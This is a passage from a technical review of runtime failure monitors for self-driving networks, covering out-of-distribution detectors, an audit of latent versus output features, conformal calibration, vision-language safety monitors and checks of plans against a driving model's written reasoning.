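Guérin and colleagues ran this test with two networks and 27 sets of unusual images, which contained new categories, altered images or adversarial attacks (images changed deliberately to fool the network). They simulated the perfect detector by using the known labels of which images were unusual. With new categories, its median recall (the share of the network's errors it caught) was below 93%. Its precision was 100%, meaning every answer it rejected was wrong, because the right category wasn't among the network's options. With altered images and adversarial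 attacks, recall was even lower, and many of the rejected answers were correct.

The same study also compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but it showed no such advantage at detecting unusual, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick one that misses more errors.

The team suggests improving monitors that learn what is normal by leaving out any training images that the network gets wrong. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images. Leaving out such images raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at 0.68. For a steering network, the equivalent would be to leave out the parts of a normal lap where the car nearly left its lane.

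All these tests used image classifiers. In driving, SelfOracle raised more false alarms in changed weather, partly because the car can handle some unfamiliar scenes safely. Unusual features also predicted errors only moderately well in the lane-mapping network that Advani and colleagues monitored.

### Noticing that the old threshold no longer fits

A monitor could be more useful in a new place if the car first detected that conditions had changed. *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* describes a way to do this for a segmentation network. Developers train an autoencoder on the same images as the segmentation network and store the distribution of its reconstruction quality on those images. The car collects a second distribution as it drives and measures how far apart the two are.

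The measure is the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose reconstruction quality is 30, 31 and 32 decibels on three training images and 24, 26 and 28 on three new ones. Paired from lowest to highest, the values differ by 6, 5 and 4 decibels, so the distance is the average, 5 decibels.

This distance correlated strongly with how well the segmentation network did on different datasets. It describes a whole collection of images, so it can't identify the moment before a failure. But a developer could use it to detect when a car has moved too far from its training conditions for the old threshold to be reliable.

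A familiarity monitor is fairly easy to recalibrate, because setting a new threshold requires only data from normal driving in the new place. The car needs some other protection until the new threshold is ready. The new threshold also can't fix a familiarity ranking that no longer predicts errors. In India, it could limit the alarm to the least familiar 5% of images, but the segmentation results suggest that many errors would be in the other 95%.

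Some monitors depend on a particular place by design. Rahman and colleagues report that Gurau and colleagues predicted how well a robot's pedestrian detector would work at a location from its results on earlier visits, and let the robot drive itself only where they expected the detector to do well. This could suit a taxi service that covers the same streets every day, but in a new city there would be no earlier results to base predictions on.

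### From artificial rain to a real car

Moving from a simulator to a real road changes more than moving between two photo datasets. Stocco, Grewal and their colleagues calibrated and tested SelfOracle, ThirdEye and the DAVE-2 ensembles on the same Udacity tracks, so their results don't measure how well the monitors' scores would work in another simulator or on a physical car.

The foundation-model benchmark gives indirect evidence about one part of the change, the difference between artificial and real weather. Grounding DINO with a flow missed none of the artificial rain but 35% of the real rain. Keser and colleagues explain that the artificial rain appears as drops on the camera lens, while the real photographs mostly show wet roads and leftover moisture. A simulator that draws falling rain but leaves the road dry could also give misleading results.

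Artificial weather can also make a monitor look worse than it is. CLIP with a flow missed 67% of the images with light artificial fog and 47% of those with artificial lens flare, but only 4% of the real fog and 3% of the real snow. This comparison depends on the strength of the weather, since real datasets may contain much thicker fog than the lightest artificial setting. The ACDC photographs also had their own separately fitted monitors, so no single threshold was tested on both artificial and real weather.

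Developers would probably have to refit all the Udacity monitors for a real car. An autoencoder trained on Udacity's simulated scenery would reconstruct real camera images badly in any weather, so its alarm would be on constantly, as on the Indian roads. ThirdEye and the ensembles would need driving networks trained on real roads. Developers would still need examples of failures to measure how many the monitors catch.

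Kuhn's ensemble did poorly on the BMW recordings, but that test changed the task as well as the setting. Researchers could isolate the effect of the setting by letting one member of the ensemble steer a real car on a closed track. They would set the threshold beforehand from normal laps and count each time a safety driver had to stop the car from leaving its lane.

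## Does a monitor need to look inside the network?

A monitor may not always need to look inside the network, since one of the BMW monitors predicted takeovers fairly well from the planned paths alone. The usual argument for white-box monitors such as ThirdEye is that a network's internals contain signs of trouble that its outputs don't.

In September 2026, Advani and colleagues published an audit that tests this justification on two systems. It separates predictive value from added value. Latent features have predictive value if a monitor can predict failures from them, and added value only if they improve a monitor that already has the network's outputs and the vehicle's state. Engine noise, for example, predicts a car's speed but adds little for someone who can read the speedometer.

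### A lane map and a planned path

The first system is LaneSegNet, the lane-mapping network. *Optimizing LaneSegNet for Real-Time Lane Topology Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides it into a feature extractor, a lane encoder, a lane decoder and a prediction head. Each lane segment in its output has a centreline and two boundaries, and each of these lines is a series of evenly spaced 3D points (*ImagineMap*, 2024).

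The second, VAD, plans the car's path. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it turns images from several cameras into a structured list of lanes and road users, and plans from that list. The plan has six positions, one for each half second of the next three seconds.

For LaneSegNet, a failure is again an average error of more than half a metre. Advani and colleagues matched each predicted lane with at most one true lane. They measured the distances between nearest points on the predicted and true lines, in both directions, and averaged them over the centreline, the boundaries and all the matched lanes. The average therefore leaves out any lane that LaneSegNet missed or predicted where none existed.

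For VAD, they compared the planned positions pₖ with the positions hₖ where the human driver actually went:

average error = (1/6) · Σ ‖pₖ − hₖ‖

A plan fails if its average error exceeds 2 metres, so it can fail without being dangerous. Suppose a plan follows the human's route exactly but is 1.2 metres per second (about 4 km/h) too fast. The six errors are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 metres, and their average of 2.1 counts as a failure. Differences in speed or timing were more common than sideways differences. After three seconds, 79% of the plans were more than a metre off along the road, compared with 31.5% sideways.

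### Three questions and their answers

Advani and colleagues asked whether unusual latent features go with errors, whether a small trained classifier can predict failures from latent features, and whether those features add anything once the monitor has the outputs and vehicle state. The table gives the AUROC:

| Monitor | Lane maps | Planned paths |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the latent features are | 0.729 | 0.526 |
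| Classifier trained on latent features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Classifier trained on outputs (for VAD, also vehicle state and command) | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Classifier trained on both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The 0.526 is for a slightly broader label that also counts new collisions. Unusual features were a moderate sign of errors in lane maps but almost useless as a sign of errors in planned paths. One likely reason is that VAD's features were averaged over the whole scene, which loses the positions of everything in it. The human driver may also happen to brake on an ordinary street, where the features would not be unusual.

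The output monitor for LaneSegNet uses 167 numbers computed from the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, curvature and smoothness, and how much their width varies. An abrupt change in width can suggest an error because real lanes rarely have one. For VAD, the monitor uses only 24 numbers: twelve for the planned path, nine for the car's own state, and three for the driving command (turn left, go straight or turn right).

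These 24 numbers work well only in combination. On the broader label, vehicle state and command had an AUROC of 0.753, and the planned path and command had 0.815. VAD's latent planning features scored higher than either, at 0.844, but all 24 numbers together reached 0.900. The monitor needs both the path and the speed because a 20-metre path is normal for a car at 25 km/h but requires hard braking at 50 km/h. A study that compared the latent features with the path alone would have favoured the latent features.

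The published failure rates also show what happens if a monitor rejects the riskiest 20% of the 5,119 test frames, of which 1,606 were failures on the broader label:

| Monitor for VAD | Failures caught | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Latent planning features | 49% | 77% |
| Outputs, vehicle state and command | 57% | 89% |
| Both | 55% | 86% |

### How much could the latent features still add?

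For LaneSegNet, Advani and colleagues tried several ways of adding latent features to the output monitor. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related frames 2,000 times, because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as separate evidence.

| Way of adding latent features | Change in AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier with all the inputs | −0.0135 | −0.0347 to 0.0080 |
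| The same, over five training runs | +0.0061 | −0.0158 to 0.0273 |
| Two separate monitors, scores combined | +0.0069 | −0.0021 to 0.0151 |

Every interval includes zero, so the audit found no clear gain from adding the latent features, though it doesn't rule out a small one. The five training runs are compatible with a gain of up to 0.027, more than half of the output monitor's 0.045 lead over the latent monitor. When the monitor rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the remaining frames was 32.86% without the latent features and only slightly lower, at 32.78%, with them.

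For VAD, Advani and colleagues plot the intervals without printing the numbers, and they report no statistically clear improvement from adding the planning features.

Adding information can lower a monitor's score because extra inputs give a classifier more accidental patterns to learn, and the latent features added 576 numbers to the input of LaneSegNet's monitor. The network computes its lanes from its latent features, so the complete features contain at least as much information as the lanes do, but the monitor received only a summary of them. For the view from above, the summary averaged the features over each quarter of the area around the car, which removes most of the detail about where a lane runs. The audit is therefore evidence against these summaries and small classifiers, and a better method of analysing the full features might still find something useful.

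### Is the monitor marking its own answer?

VAD's failure label depends on both the planned path and the human's path. The output monitor receives the planned path as an input, so the comparison may be circular, although the monitor never receives the human's path. Advani and colleagues repeated the test with other labels, including two that depend on the true positions of other road users and the edges of the road, which the output monitor has no data about.

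| What counts as a failure | Latent features | Outputs, state and command | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 m off sideways after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touching the road edge when the human's path doesn't | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The road-edge result is the best answer to the objection. The output monitor has no map, yet it did better than a monitor using the latent features, and adding those features to it didn't help. It can still learn that fast, wide turns tend to touch the edge, so the label isn't independent of the path, but any label for bad plans would depend on the path too.

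The audit is less conclusive for the road-user label, which is the label closest to a collision. Both monitors did poorly on it, and the results include no score for the two combined.

The high scores for heading are misleading. The driving command alone reached 0.795, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Suppose 2% of 900 straight drives and 50% of 100 turns fail. A monitor that only detects turns would have an AUROC of 0.84, even though it couldn't tell a good turn from a bad one. Advani and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where every monitor was close to chance at predicting heading errors on strongly curved paths.

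### A dataset where speed is almost enough

Vehicle state may predict so well partly because the VAD tests used nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small planner that received no camera images, only the car's recent motion and the driving command. Its planned paths were closer to the human driver's than VAD's were.

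Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the car drives straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing at the same speed is usually a good plan. They also tampered with VAD's inputs, using a version that feeds vehicle state directly into the planner:

| Planner | Path error, 3 s | Collision rate, 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.60 m | 0.67% |
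| VAD with blank images | 0.77 m | 1.21% |
| VAD with its speed reading halved | 4.41 m | 4.10% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.59 m | 0.85% |

With blank images, VAD detected no objects or lanes, yet its paths barely got worse. A false speed reading ruined them.

Advani and colleagues probably tested a different version of VAD. With an average error of 0.60 metres, at most 30% of plans could be more than 2 metres off, and only if all the others were perfect. In the audit, 31% were that far off or caused a new collision. The official version without vehicle state in the planner had an average error of 1.06 metres, which fits the audit better. Its planning features may contain less information about the car's speed, which the output monitor receives directly.

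The driving command is another problem. Zhai and colleagues explain that researchers usually derive it from the recording, setting it to "turn left" if the car moves more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds. If VAD's command in the audit follows this convention, it gives the output monitor a hint about the human path used to compute the monitor's label. When the command is "turn left" and the plan goes straight, the monitor can infer that the plan will end up at least 2 metres from the human path. A real car would get its command from a route planner, which has no information about exactly when the driver will turn. Repeating the main comparison without the command would show how much this hint helps the monitor.

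Researchers disagree about how to respond to the shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) presents a planner with a separate branch that makes decisions without using the vehicle's state. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends tests on recordings and blames the choice of scenes and measures. Li and colleagues' results partly support the second view. They found that the network without cameras had a slightly lower path error than VAD, but its paths touched the road edge more often.

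### RiskMonitor and the case for looking inside

The strongest evidence for using internal features comes from collision prediction. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskMonitor, which predicts whether a planned path will come within a metre of another road user. It works with planners that represent the car's plan and each road user as tokens, which are lists of numbers the planner uses to compute a path.

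One version, RiskMonitor-T, uses only these tokens. It weights each road user's token by its relevance to the plan and computes the probability of a collision. RiskMonitor-G also uses the paths that the planner predicts for other road users, expressed as distances from the car at each of the next six steps. Both learn from labelled collisions while the planner stays unchanged.

Xiong and colleagues compared the monitors with a fixed rule that raises an alarm if the planner's own predictions put a road user within a metre of the car. The table includes average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A random monitor would score about 0.08, because that is the share of plans that collide.

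| Planner | AUROC: rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G | Average precision: rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| GenAD | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| SparseDrive | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The tokens clearly have predictive value. On VAD, RiskMonitor-T scores 0.85, far above the 0.70 that Advani and colleagues got from VAD's internals for a similar one-metre label. The labels aren't identical (7.7% of frames were positive in one test and 12.8% in the other), but RiskMonitor also uses tokens from 100 road users instead of 32 and averages four trained networks. The audit's simpler classifiers may therefore have missed information in VAD's internals.

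It is harder to show that looking inside the network adds value. In average precision, RiskMonitor-T was not significantly different from the rule on any of the four planners. RiskMonitor-G was significantly better than RiskMonitor-T on all four, which shows that the predicted paths add something to the tokens. Advani and colleagues asked the reverse, whether internal features add anything to outputs. Xiong and colleagues' results can't answer that for collisions, because every version they tested includes the tokens and none was trained on the predicted paths alone. RiskMonitor-G's lead over the rule could come from the tokens or just from being trained.

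The audit's output monitor for VAD also lacked relevant outputs. It received the car's own planned path but not the paths VAD predicts for other road users, which are the obvious thing to check before a collision. So neither team has tested the strongest monitor that uses only outputs.

Tokens may be most useful when the planner fails to detect an object. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an undetected object, so a rule applied to the planner's detections couldn't check the plan against it. RiskMonitor-T still separated these collisions from safe driving with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89. But at a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught a smaller share of them than of the other collisions.

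Even the better version raised many false alarms. When Xiong and colleagues allowed one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G caught 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a plan led to a collision. It caught 71% to 84% when they allowed one every 30 seconds.

Xiong and colleagues also used the alarm to brake a simulated car driven by UniAD. The collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G, 26.5% with RiskMonitor-T and 33.3% with the rule. But every scenario in this simulator is dangerous, and the car stayed stopped after an alarm. The comparison doesn't include a car that brakes at the start of every run, which might also have avoided many of the collisions.

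### Learning what is normal or learning the error

In an earlier experiment, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) also found that learning from errors worked better than measuring unusual features. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, they attached two monitors to the latent features of a network that predicts where other road users will go. One monitor learned which features were common in training, and the other learned to predict the size of the network's error.

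The training data came from dry weather in Moscow, and part of the test data from rain, snow or other cities, such as Tel Aviv. To test how well each score predicted errors, Wiederer and colleagues removed the most uncertain predictions step by step and averaged the error of those that remained. Lower values are better:

| Score | AUROC for unfamiliar scenes | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the latent features are | 0.568 | 0.440 |
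| Error predicted from latent features | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Uncertainty in the network's own output | 0.503 | 0.244 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 0.536 |
| Perfect order | – | 0.190 |

Wiederer and colleagues conclude that a car needs both a monitor for unfamiliar scenes and one for errors. The monitor for unfamiliar scenes was only slightly better than chance, probably because the network receives tracked positions and a map instead of camera images, so snow affects its inputs only by changing how people move.

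The score based on the network's own output needs no access to the internals and no training on errors, yet it achieved 84% of the possible improvement over random order, compared with 88% for the error predictor. The gap was wider in unfamiliar conditions, where the remaining error was 0.293 for the output score and 0.272 for the error predictor, than in familiar ones, where it was 0.232 and 0.222. Internal features may help more when conditions change, although this result comes from one network on one dataset.

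### What the audit leaves open

The audit covers two networks and is a recent preprint that has had little outside scrutiny. Advani and colleagues have released failure labels for 61,432 samples, which should make it easier to test other features and classifiers. The audit uses recorded driving, so VAD's plans never controlled the car, and we can't tell from the audit which failed plans would have ended in a crash.

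The audit also trained and tested each monitor on the same dataset, so it can't show whether outputs or latent features work better in a new place. The output monitor for VAD could do worse there if it has mostly learned which speeds and turns go with errors in nuScenes, much as the BMW monitor learned to associate low speed with takeovers. nuScenes includes driving in Boston, where cars keep to the right, and Singapore, where they keep to the left. As a first test, researchers could train both kinds of monitor on one city and test them on the other with their thresholds unchanged.

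## Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text. The output monitor for VAD in the previous section compared the planned path with the car's speed but received no information about the road ahead. A VLM can compare the plan with the scene.

In one 2026 design, a vision-language model (VLM) receives a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and estimates whether the path is safe. In another design from the same year, the driving model is itself a VLM that writes out its reasoning, and a separate model checks whether the planned path matches that reasoning.

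### A planned path drawn on the camera image

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) give a VLM the front camera image with the planned path marked in blue and ask it whether the path is safe. The monitor doesn't use the planner's internals, so it can run beside any planner that outputs a path.

The tests covered two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2. The data came from the CARLA simulator, where a driving model called SimLingo planned the paths. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds without replanning leads to a collision. The dataset has 40,455 frames from 90 drives through 30 scenarios, which involve hard braking, pedestrians on the road, or a wall.

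With a plain question, Qwen3-VL flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe paths and 0.3% of the safe ones, while Cosmos-Reason2 flagged 39.1% of the unsafe paths and 1.9% of the safe ones. Since both models flagged very few safe paths, a more sensitive threshold could catch more of the unsafe ones.

To get a score they could threshold, the team trained a simple classifier on labelled collisions. The classifier takes the latent features from just before the VLM's answer and outputs a probability p that the path is unsafe. The team did not change the VLM, which works here mainly as an image encoder, like the foundation models in the familiarity monitors.

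### How 199 unsafe examples set the threshold

SelfOracle sets an expected false-alarm rate by fitting a Gamma curve to data from normal driving. Conformal calibration can instead limit the share of failures that a monitor misses. It needs labelled failures that were not used to train the classifier, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

Each unsafe example gets the score r = 1 − p, so a high score means that the classifier overlooked the danger. For n unsafe examples and an acceptable miss rate α, the developers sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

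k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm when a new path's score 1 − p is at or below this threshold.

With 199 unsafe examples and a 5% miss rate, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th score is 0.83, the monitor raises an alarm whenever p is at least 0.17, even though a path with p = 0.17 is probably safe by the classifier's estimate.

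The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally likely. Suppose there are 200 unsafe paths, 199 for calibration and one new. Ignoring ties, the new path's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The alarm goes off if the rank is 190 or lower, so the monitor misses the path only at the other ten ranks, and the probability of a miss is 10/200, or 5%.

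Calibration limits missed unsafe paths to 5% even if the classifier is inaccurate, but a worse classifier raises more false alarms. One that assigned probabilities at random would still miss 5% of unsafe paths, but it would also flag about 95% of safe ones.

For a 5% miss rate, the method needs at least 19 unsafe examples. With fewer, k is larger than n and the monitor must always raise the alarm. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) developed a similar method for driver warnings and found that about 30 examples were enough in practice. They also proved that if a monitor uses only the order of the scores, and has T unsafe examples and a guaranteed miss rate of ε, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine examples and a 5% miss rate, that minimum is 50%.

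### What the 5% refers to

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. With a single set of 199 examples, the true miss rate will typically be between 3.5% and 6.5%. With 19 examples, it has about a one in seven chance of being above 10%.

Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues explain that each new case must be exchangeable with the calibration data, but new cases need not be independent of each other. A monitor that misses one cyclist at dusk may therefore miss several more that evening. They argue that such clusters matter little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. They found that misses were not highly correlated on two real driving datasets.

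A monitor checks many plans during a drive, and *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to whole trajectories. Its method calibrates on the states where a robot made an error. If the monitor would raise an alarm at 95% of such states, also checking earlier states can only add warnings, so at most 5% of failing drives go without one. If 10% of all drives fail, at most 0.5% of all drives fail without a warning. The extra checks can also produce more false alarms, and the guarantee doesn't cover how early the warning comes.

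### When the answer is both safe and unsafe

Marques and colleagues calibrate the "safe" label in the same way, using safe examples and p as the score. The monitor's answer is a set containing every label whose score is within its threshold. Suppose that "unsafe" is included when p is at least 0.17 and "safe" when p is at most 0.60:

| Estimated probability that the path is unsafe | Answer | Alarm |
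|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Safe | No |
| 0.40 | Safe and unsafe | Yes |
| 0.90 | Unsafe | Yes |

A set with both labels means the monitor can't rule out either at the chosen error rate. The alarm goes off because the set includes "unsafe", but the team suggests that a car could respond differently than to "unsafe" alone. The set can also be empty if the thresholds leave a gap between them. The team's rule gives no alarm in that case, although treating an empty set as a warning would be more cautious.

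Separate thresholds matter because safe paths greatly outnumber unsafe ones. With a shared threshold, a monitor could judge 90% of all paths correctly while missing most of the unsafe ones. In the team's test, a shared threshold in the final calibration step reduced the share of unsafe paths caught to 71% with Qwen3-VL and 67% with Cosmos-Reason2.

### Giving similar scenes more weight

Danger may be harder to detect in some scenes than in others, so a single threshold may be too strict for one scene and too lenient for another. The localized version gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current scene.

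The team reduces the VLM's features to two coordinates, which places similar scenes close together. An example at distance d from the current scene gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/h), where h controls how quickly the weight falls. An example at distance h counts 37% as much as one at distance zero, and one at distance 3h counts 5% as much. For a 10% miss rate, the local threshold is set so that examples scoring at or below it make up 90% of the total weight.

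This threshold has no guarantee of its own, so the team corrects it with a second set of labelled examples. They subtract each unsafe example's local threshold from its score, rank the differences, and use the same formula to choose one as the correction. Adding it to every local threshold restores the guarantee, because the earlier argument about ranks also applies to the differences. The second set had 856 unsafe frames, so for a 10% miss rate the correction is the 772nd smallest difference.

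The guarantee still covers only the average over all unsafe cases, so the monitor could miss more than 10% of them at a particular kind of junction and fewer elsewhere. Marques and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual input from finite data without further assumptions.

### Nine in ten unsafe paths caught, half the safe ones flagged

The team tested the monitor on 15,321 frames from scenarios that were not in the calibration data. The path was unsafe in 2,489 of these frames. The target miss rate was 10%.

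| Method | Unsafe paths caught, Qwen3-VL | Unsafe paths caught, Cosmos-Reason2 | Safe paths flagged, Qwen3-VL | Safe paths flagged, Cosmos-Reason2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM's direct answer | 4.6% | 39.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| One threshold for all scenes | 77.5% | 80.5% | 27.7% | 30.4% |
| Localized, without the trained classifier | 99.2% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| Full localized monitor | 89.6% | 88.4% | 51.8% | 44.5% |

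The full monitor came close to the 90% target but flagged about half of the safe paths. With Qwen3-VL, only about one alarm in four was correct. Its F3 score works out at 0.71, compared with 0.66 for a monitor that always raises an alarm. For about two thirds of its alarms, the answer included both labels.

Without the trained classifier, the localized monitor raised the alarm almost constantly. The VLMs' own probabilities contained some information, since a fixed threshold on those from Cosmos-Reason2 caught 78% of unsafe paths and flagged 37% of safe ones. But catching 90% of unsafe paths required a threshold that also flagged nearly every safe path, probably because the model was very confident that some paths leading to collisions were safe.

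It's also unclear how much the local weighting helps. With Qwen3-VL, it caught 12 percentage points more of the unsafe paths than a single threshold did, but flagged 24 points more of the safe ones. A more sensitive single threshold would also have caught more unsafe paths and flagged more safe ones. A fair comparison would set the two methods to the same false-alarm rate.

Marques and colleagues don't report how long a check takes. In a car, the VLM would have to process a new image for every plan it checked.

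### Predicting a probability without a language model

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict safety from recent camera images without using language. They tested their networks on a racing game, a pole-balancing task, and small physical cars that had to stay in the right-hand lane. Some of the networks predict safety directly, while others forecast future images or latent features and then classify the forecast.

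The networks output a probability that the system will be safe a set number of frames ahead. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 80% of the moments given an 80% probability turn out safe. For a simple image classifier predicting 60 frames ahead in the racing game, calibration cut the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 0.072 to 0.008.

The team then used conformal prediction to bound this gap. They grouped similar predictions, repeatedly sampled from each group, and ranked the differences between the average prediction and the share of cases that were safe. The average bound for the racing game was 0.092, so a prediction of 80% becomes a range from about 71% to 89%. On test data, the bounds contained the true error about 96% of the time in the racing game and 98.5% with the physical cars, compared with a target of 95%.

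A bound on this gap doesn't limit missed failures, since a network that always predicted the average chance of safety would be well calibrated. Mao and colleagues measured missed failures separately and called them false positives, because "safe" was their positive class. Their most accurate network for the racing game missed 18% of unsafe outcomes when predicting 60 frames ahead and 36% at 180 frames.

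### When new roads or weather break the guarantee

The 5% in the worked example holds only if the new unsafe path is as likely as any of the other 199 to have the highest score. Fog can make a pedestrian barely visible, so the classifier may give unsafe paths a lower p and therefore a higher score. If 30% of unsafe paths in fog score above the old threshold, the monitor misses 30% of them.

In Marques and colleagues' own test, the guarantee failed for the monitor with one threshold for all scenes. In theory, this monitor should also miss at most 10% of unsafe paths, but it missed 22.5% in the new scenarios with Qwen3-VL. The localized monitor came much closer to the target, missing 10.4% and 11.6%, but the guarantee can't explain this success because the same guarantee failed for the simpler monitor. The team also notes that the results are sensitive to the settings for the local weighting.

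The assumption was already doubtful before the scenarios changed, because neighbouring frames from one drive are very similar. The 856 unsafe frames came from a few scenarios, so they provide much less evidence than 856 separate incidents would. A new planner would cause a similar problem, because this threshold came from SimLingo's unsafe paths.

In Mao and colleagues' racing game tests, one image classifier missed 0.4% of unsafe cases on normal images but 53% on unfamiliar, distorted images produced by the forecasting network. They reduced the miss rate on distorted images to 7% by adjusting the classifier for each image until it gave confident, consistent answers for several altered copies. This adjustment required no new labels. The distortions came only from the forecasts, so the test doesn't show whether the method would work equally well in snow or in another country.

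Another option is to collect a new calibration set. Luo and colleagues consider this practical because most of their experiments needed only about 50 unsafe examples. In their driving tests, "unsafe" meant that another road user came too close, which happens far more often than a collision. Their monitor predicted the movements of nearby road users and used the predicted distance as its score. It kept the miss rate below the limit on real driving data, with false-alarm rates under 1% in many set-ups. A monitor like Marques and colleagues' would have to use near misses or simulated crashes for calibration, and the guarantee would then apply only to failures like those.

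### Comparing a plan with its written reasoning

The second design doesn't need collisions for training. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) uses the reasoning that NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 generates before it plans a path. If the text describes a lane change but the path keeps the car in its lane, at least one may be wrong.

The team collected 150 pieces of reasoning, each paired with a path, in AlpaSim, a simulator with scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first checked whether each piece of reasoning was reliable enough to use as a standard. It had to describe things visible in the images, propose a safe manoeuvre and make logical sense. Only 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 included claims that the images didn't support, such as describing a vehicle as ahead when it was in the next lane. Reasoning about staying in the lane passed in 61 of 75 cases, but reasoning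 about lane changes passed in 16 of 42.

The team tested the monitors only on the 100 reliable pairs. Human annotators found that the path didn't match the reasoning in 26 of them, and that nine of the paths were unsafe. One annotator labelled most of the pairs, and a second checked only ten.

### Measuring the path from the lane

The model that compares the reasoning with the planned path, called the judge, receives the reasoning, a numerical description of the path, a scoring guide and a few examples, but no camera image. The basic description lists the car's position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration every 0.8 seconds over the 6.4-second plan. The judge returns a score from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 sets off the alarm.

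If the shape of the road isn't known, following a bend can look like a change of direction. In one case, the reasoning was to nudge left around a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car did move left as described, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

The lane-aware version therefore adds the car's distance from the lane centre, its progress along the lane, and how much the path and the road each change heading. Yu and colleagues compared the two versions with four judges. Three are language models, and the fourth, Jev 1.14, gives a probability for each possible score without generating text.

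| Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26), basic | Mismatches caught, lane-aware | False alarms (of 74), basic | False alarms, lane-aware | F1, basic | F1, lane-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 23 | 28 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 21 | 16 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 21 | 15 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 | 23 | 28 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

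Most of the gain comes from fewer false alarms. The small Qwen model with lane information did better than the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 without it. A simpler monitor that matched phrases to types of movement had an F1 of 0.38, slightly below the 0.41 that a monitor would get by always raising an alarm.

The judges still made mistakes when the reasoning was about another vehicle. Checking "keep distance" requires the gap to the car ahead, but the judges received only the self-driving car's own motion. Qwen3.5-4B flagged one safe plan because the self-driving car accelerated slightly.

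The lane-aware version also needs a detailed map, which may not exist in a new area. It compares the planned path with the route on the map that fits it best. If the plan takes the wrong branch at a fork, the monitor may compare it with that same branch, and the path will look like normal lane keeping. The road's change in heading could still reveal the mistake if the reasoning specified a turn.

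### Unsafe plans that match their reasoning

A perfect consistency monitor would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths but missed the other two, which matched their reasoning. Yu and colleagues also collected 15 unsafe paths from hazardous or unusual scenes, and five of those matched their reasoning. A path can match and still be dangerous because the text leaves out many details. For example, "slow down for the pedestrian" also describes a car that brakes too late.

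The next table shows how many unsafe and safe plans the monitors flagged. For comparison, the team adapted SelfOracle to AlpaSim and added a simple rule that raises an alarm if another road user is in the area the car could reach within two seconds.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Hazardous-scene plans flagged (of 15, all unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
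| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 10 |
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-second rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |

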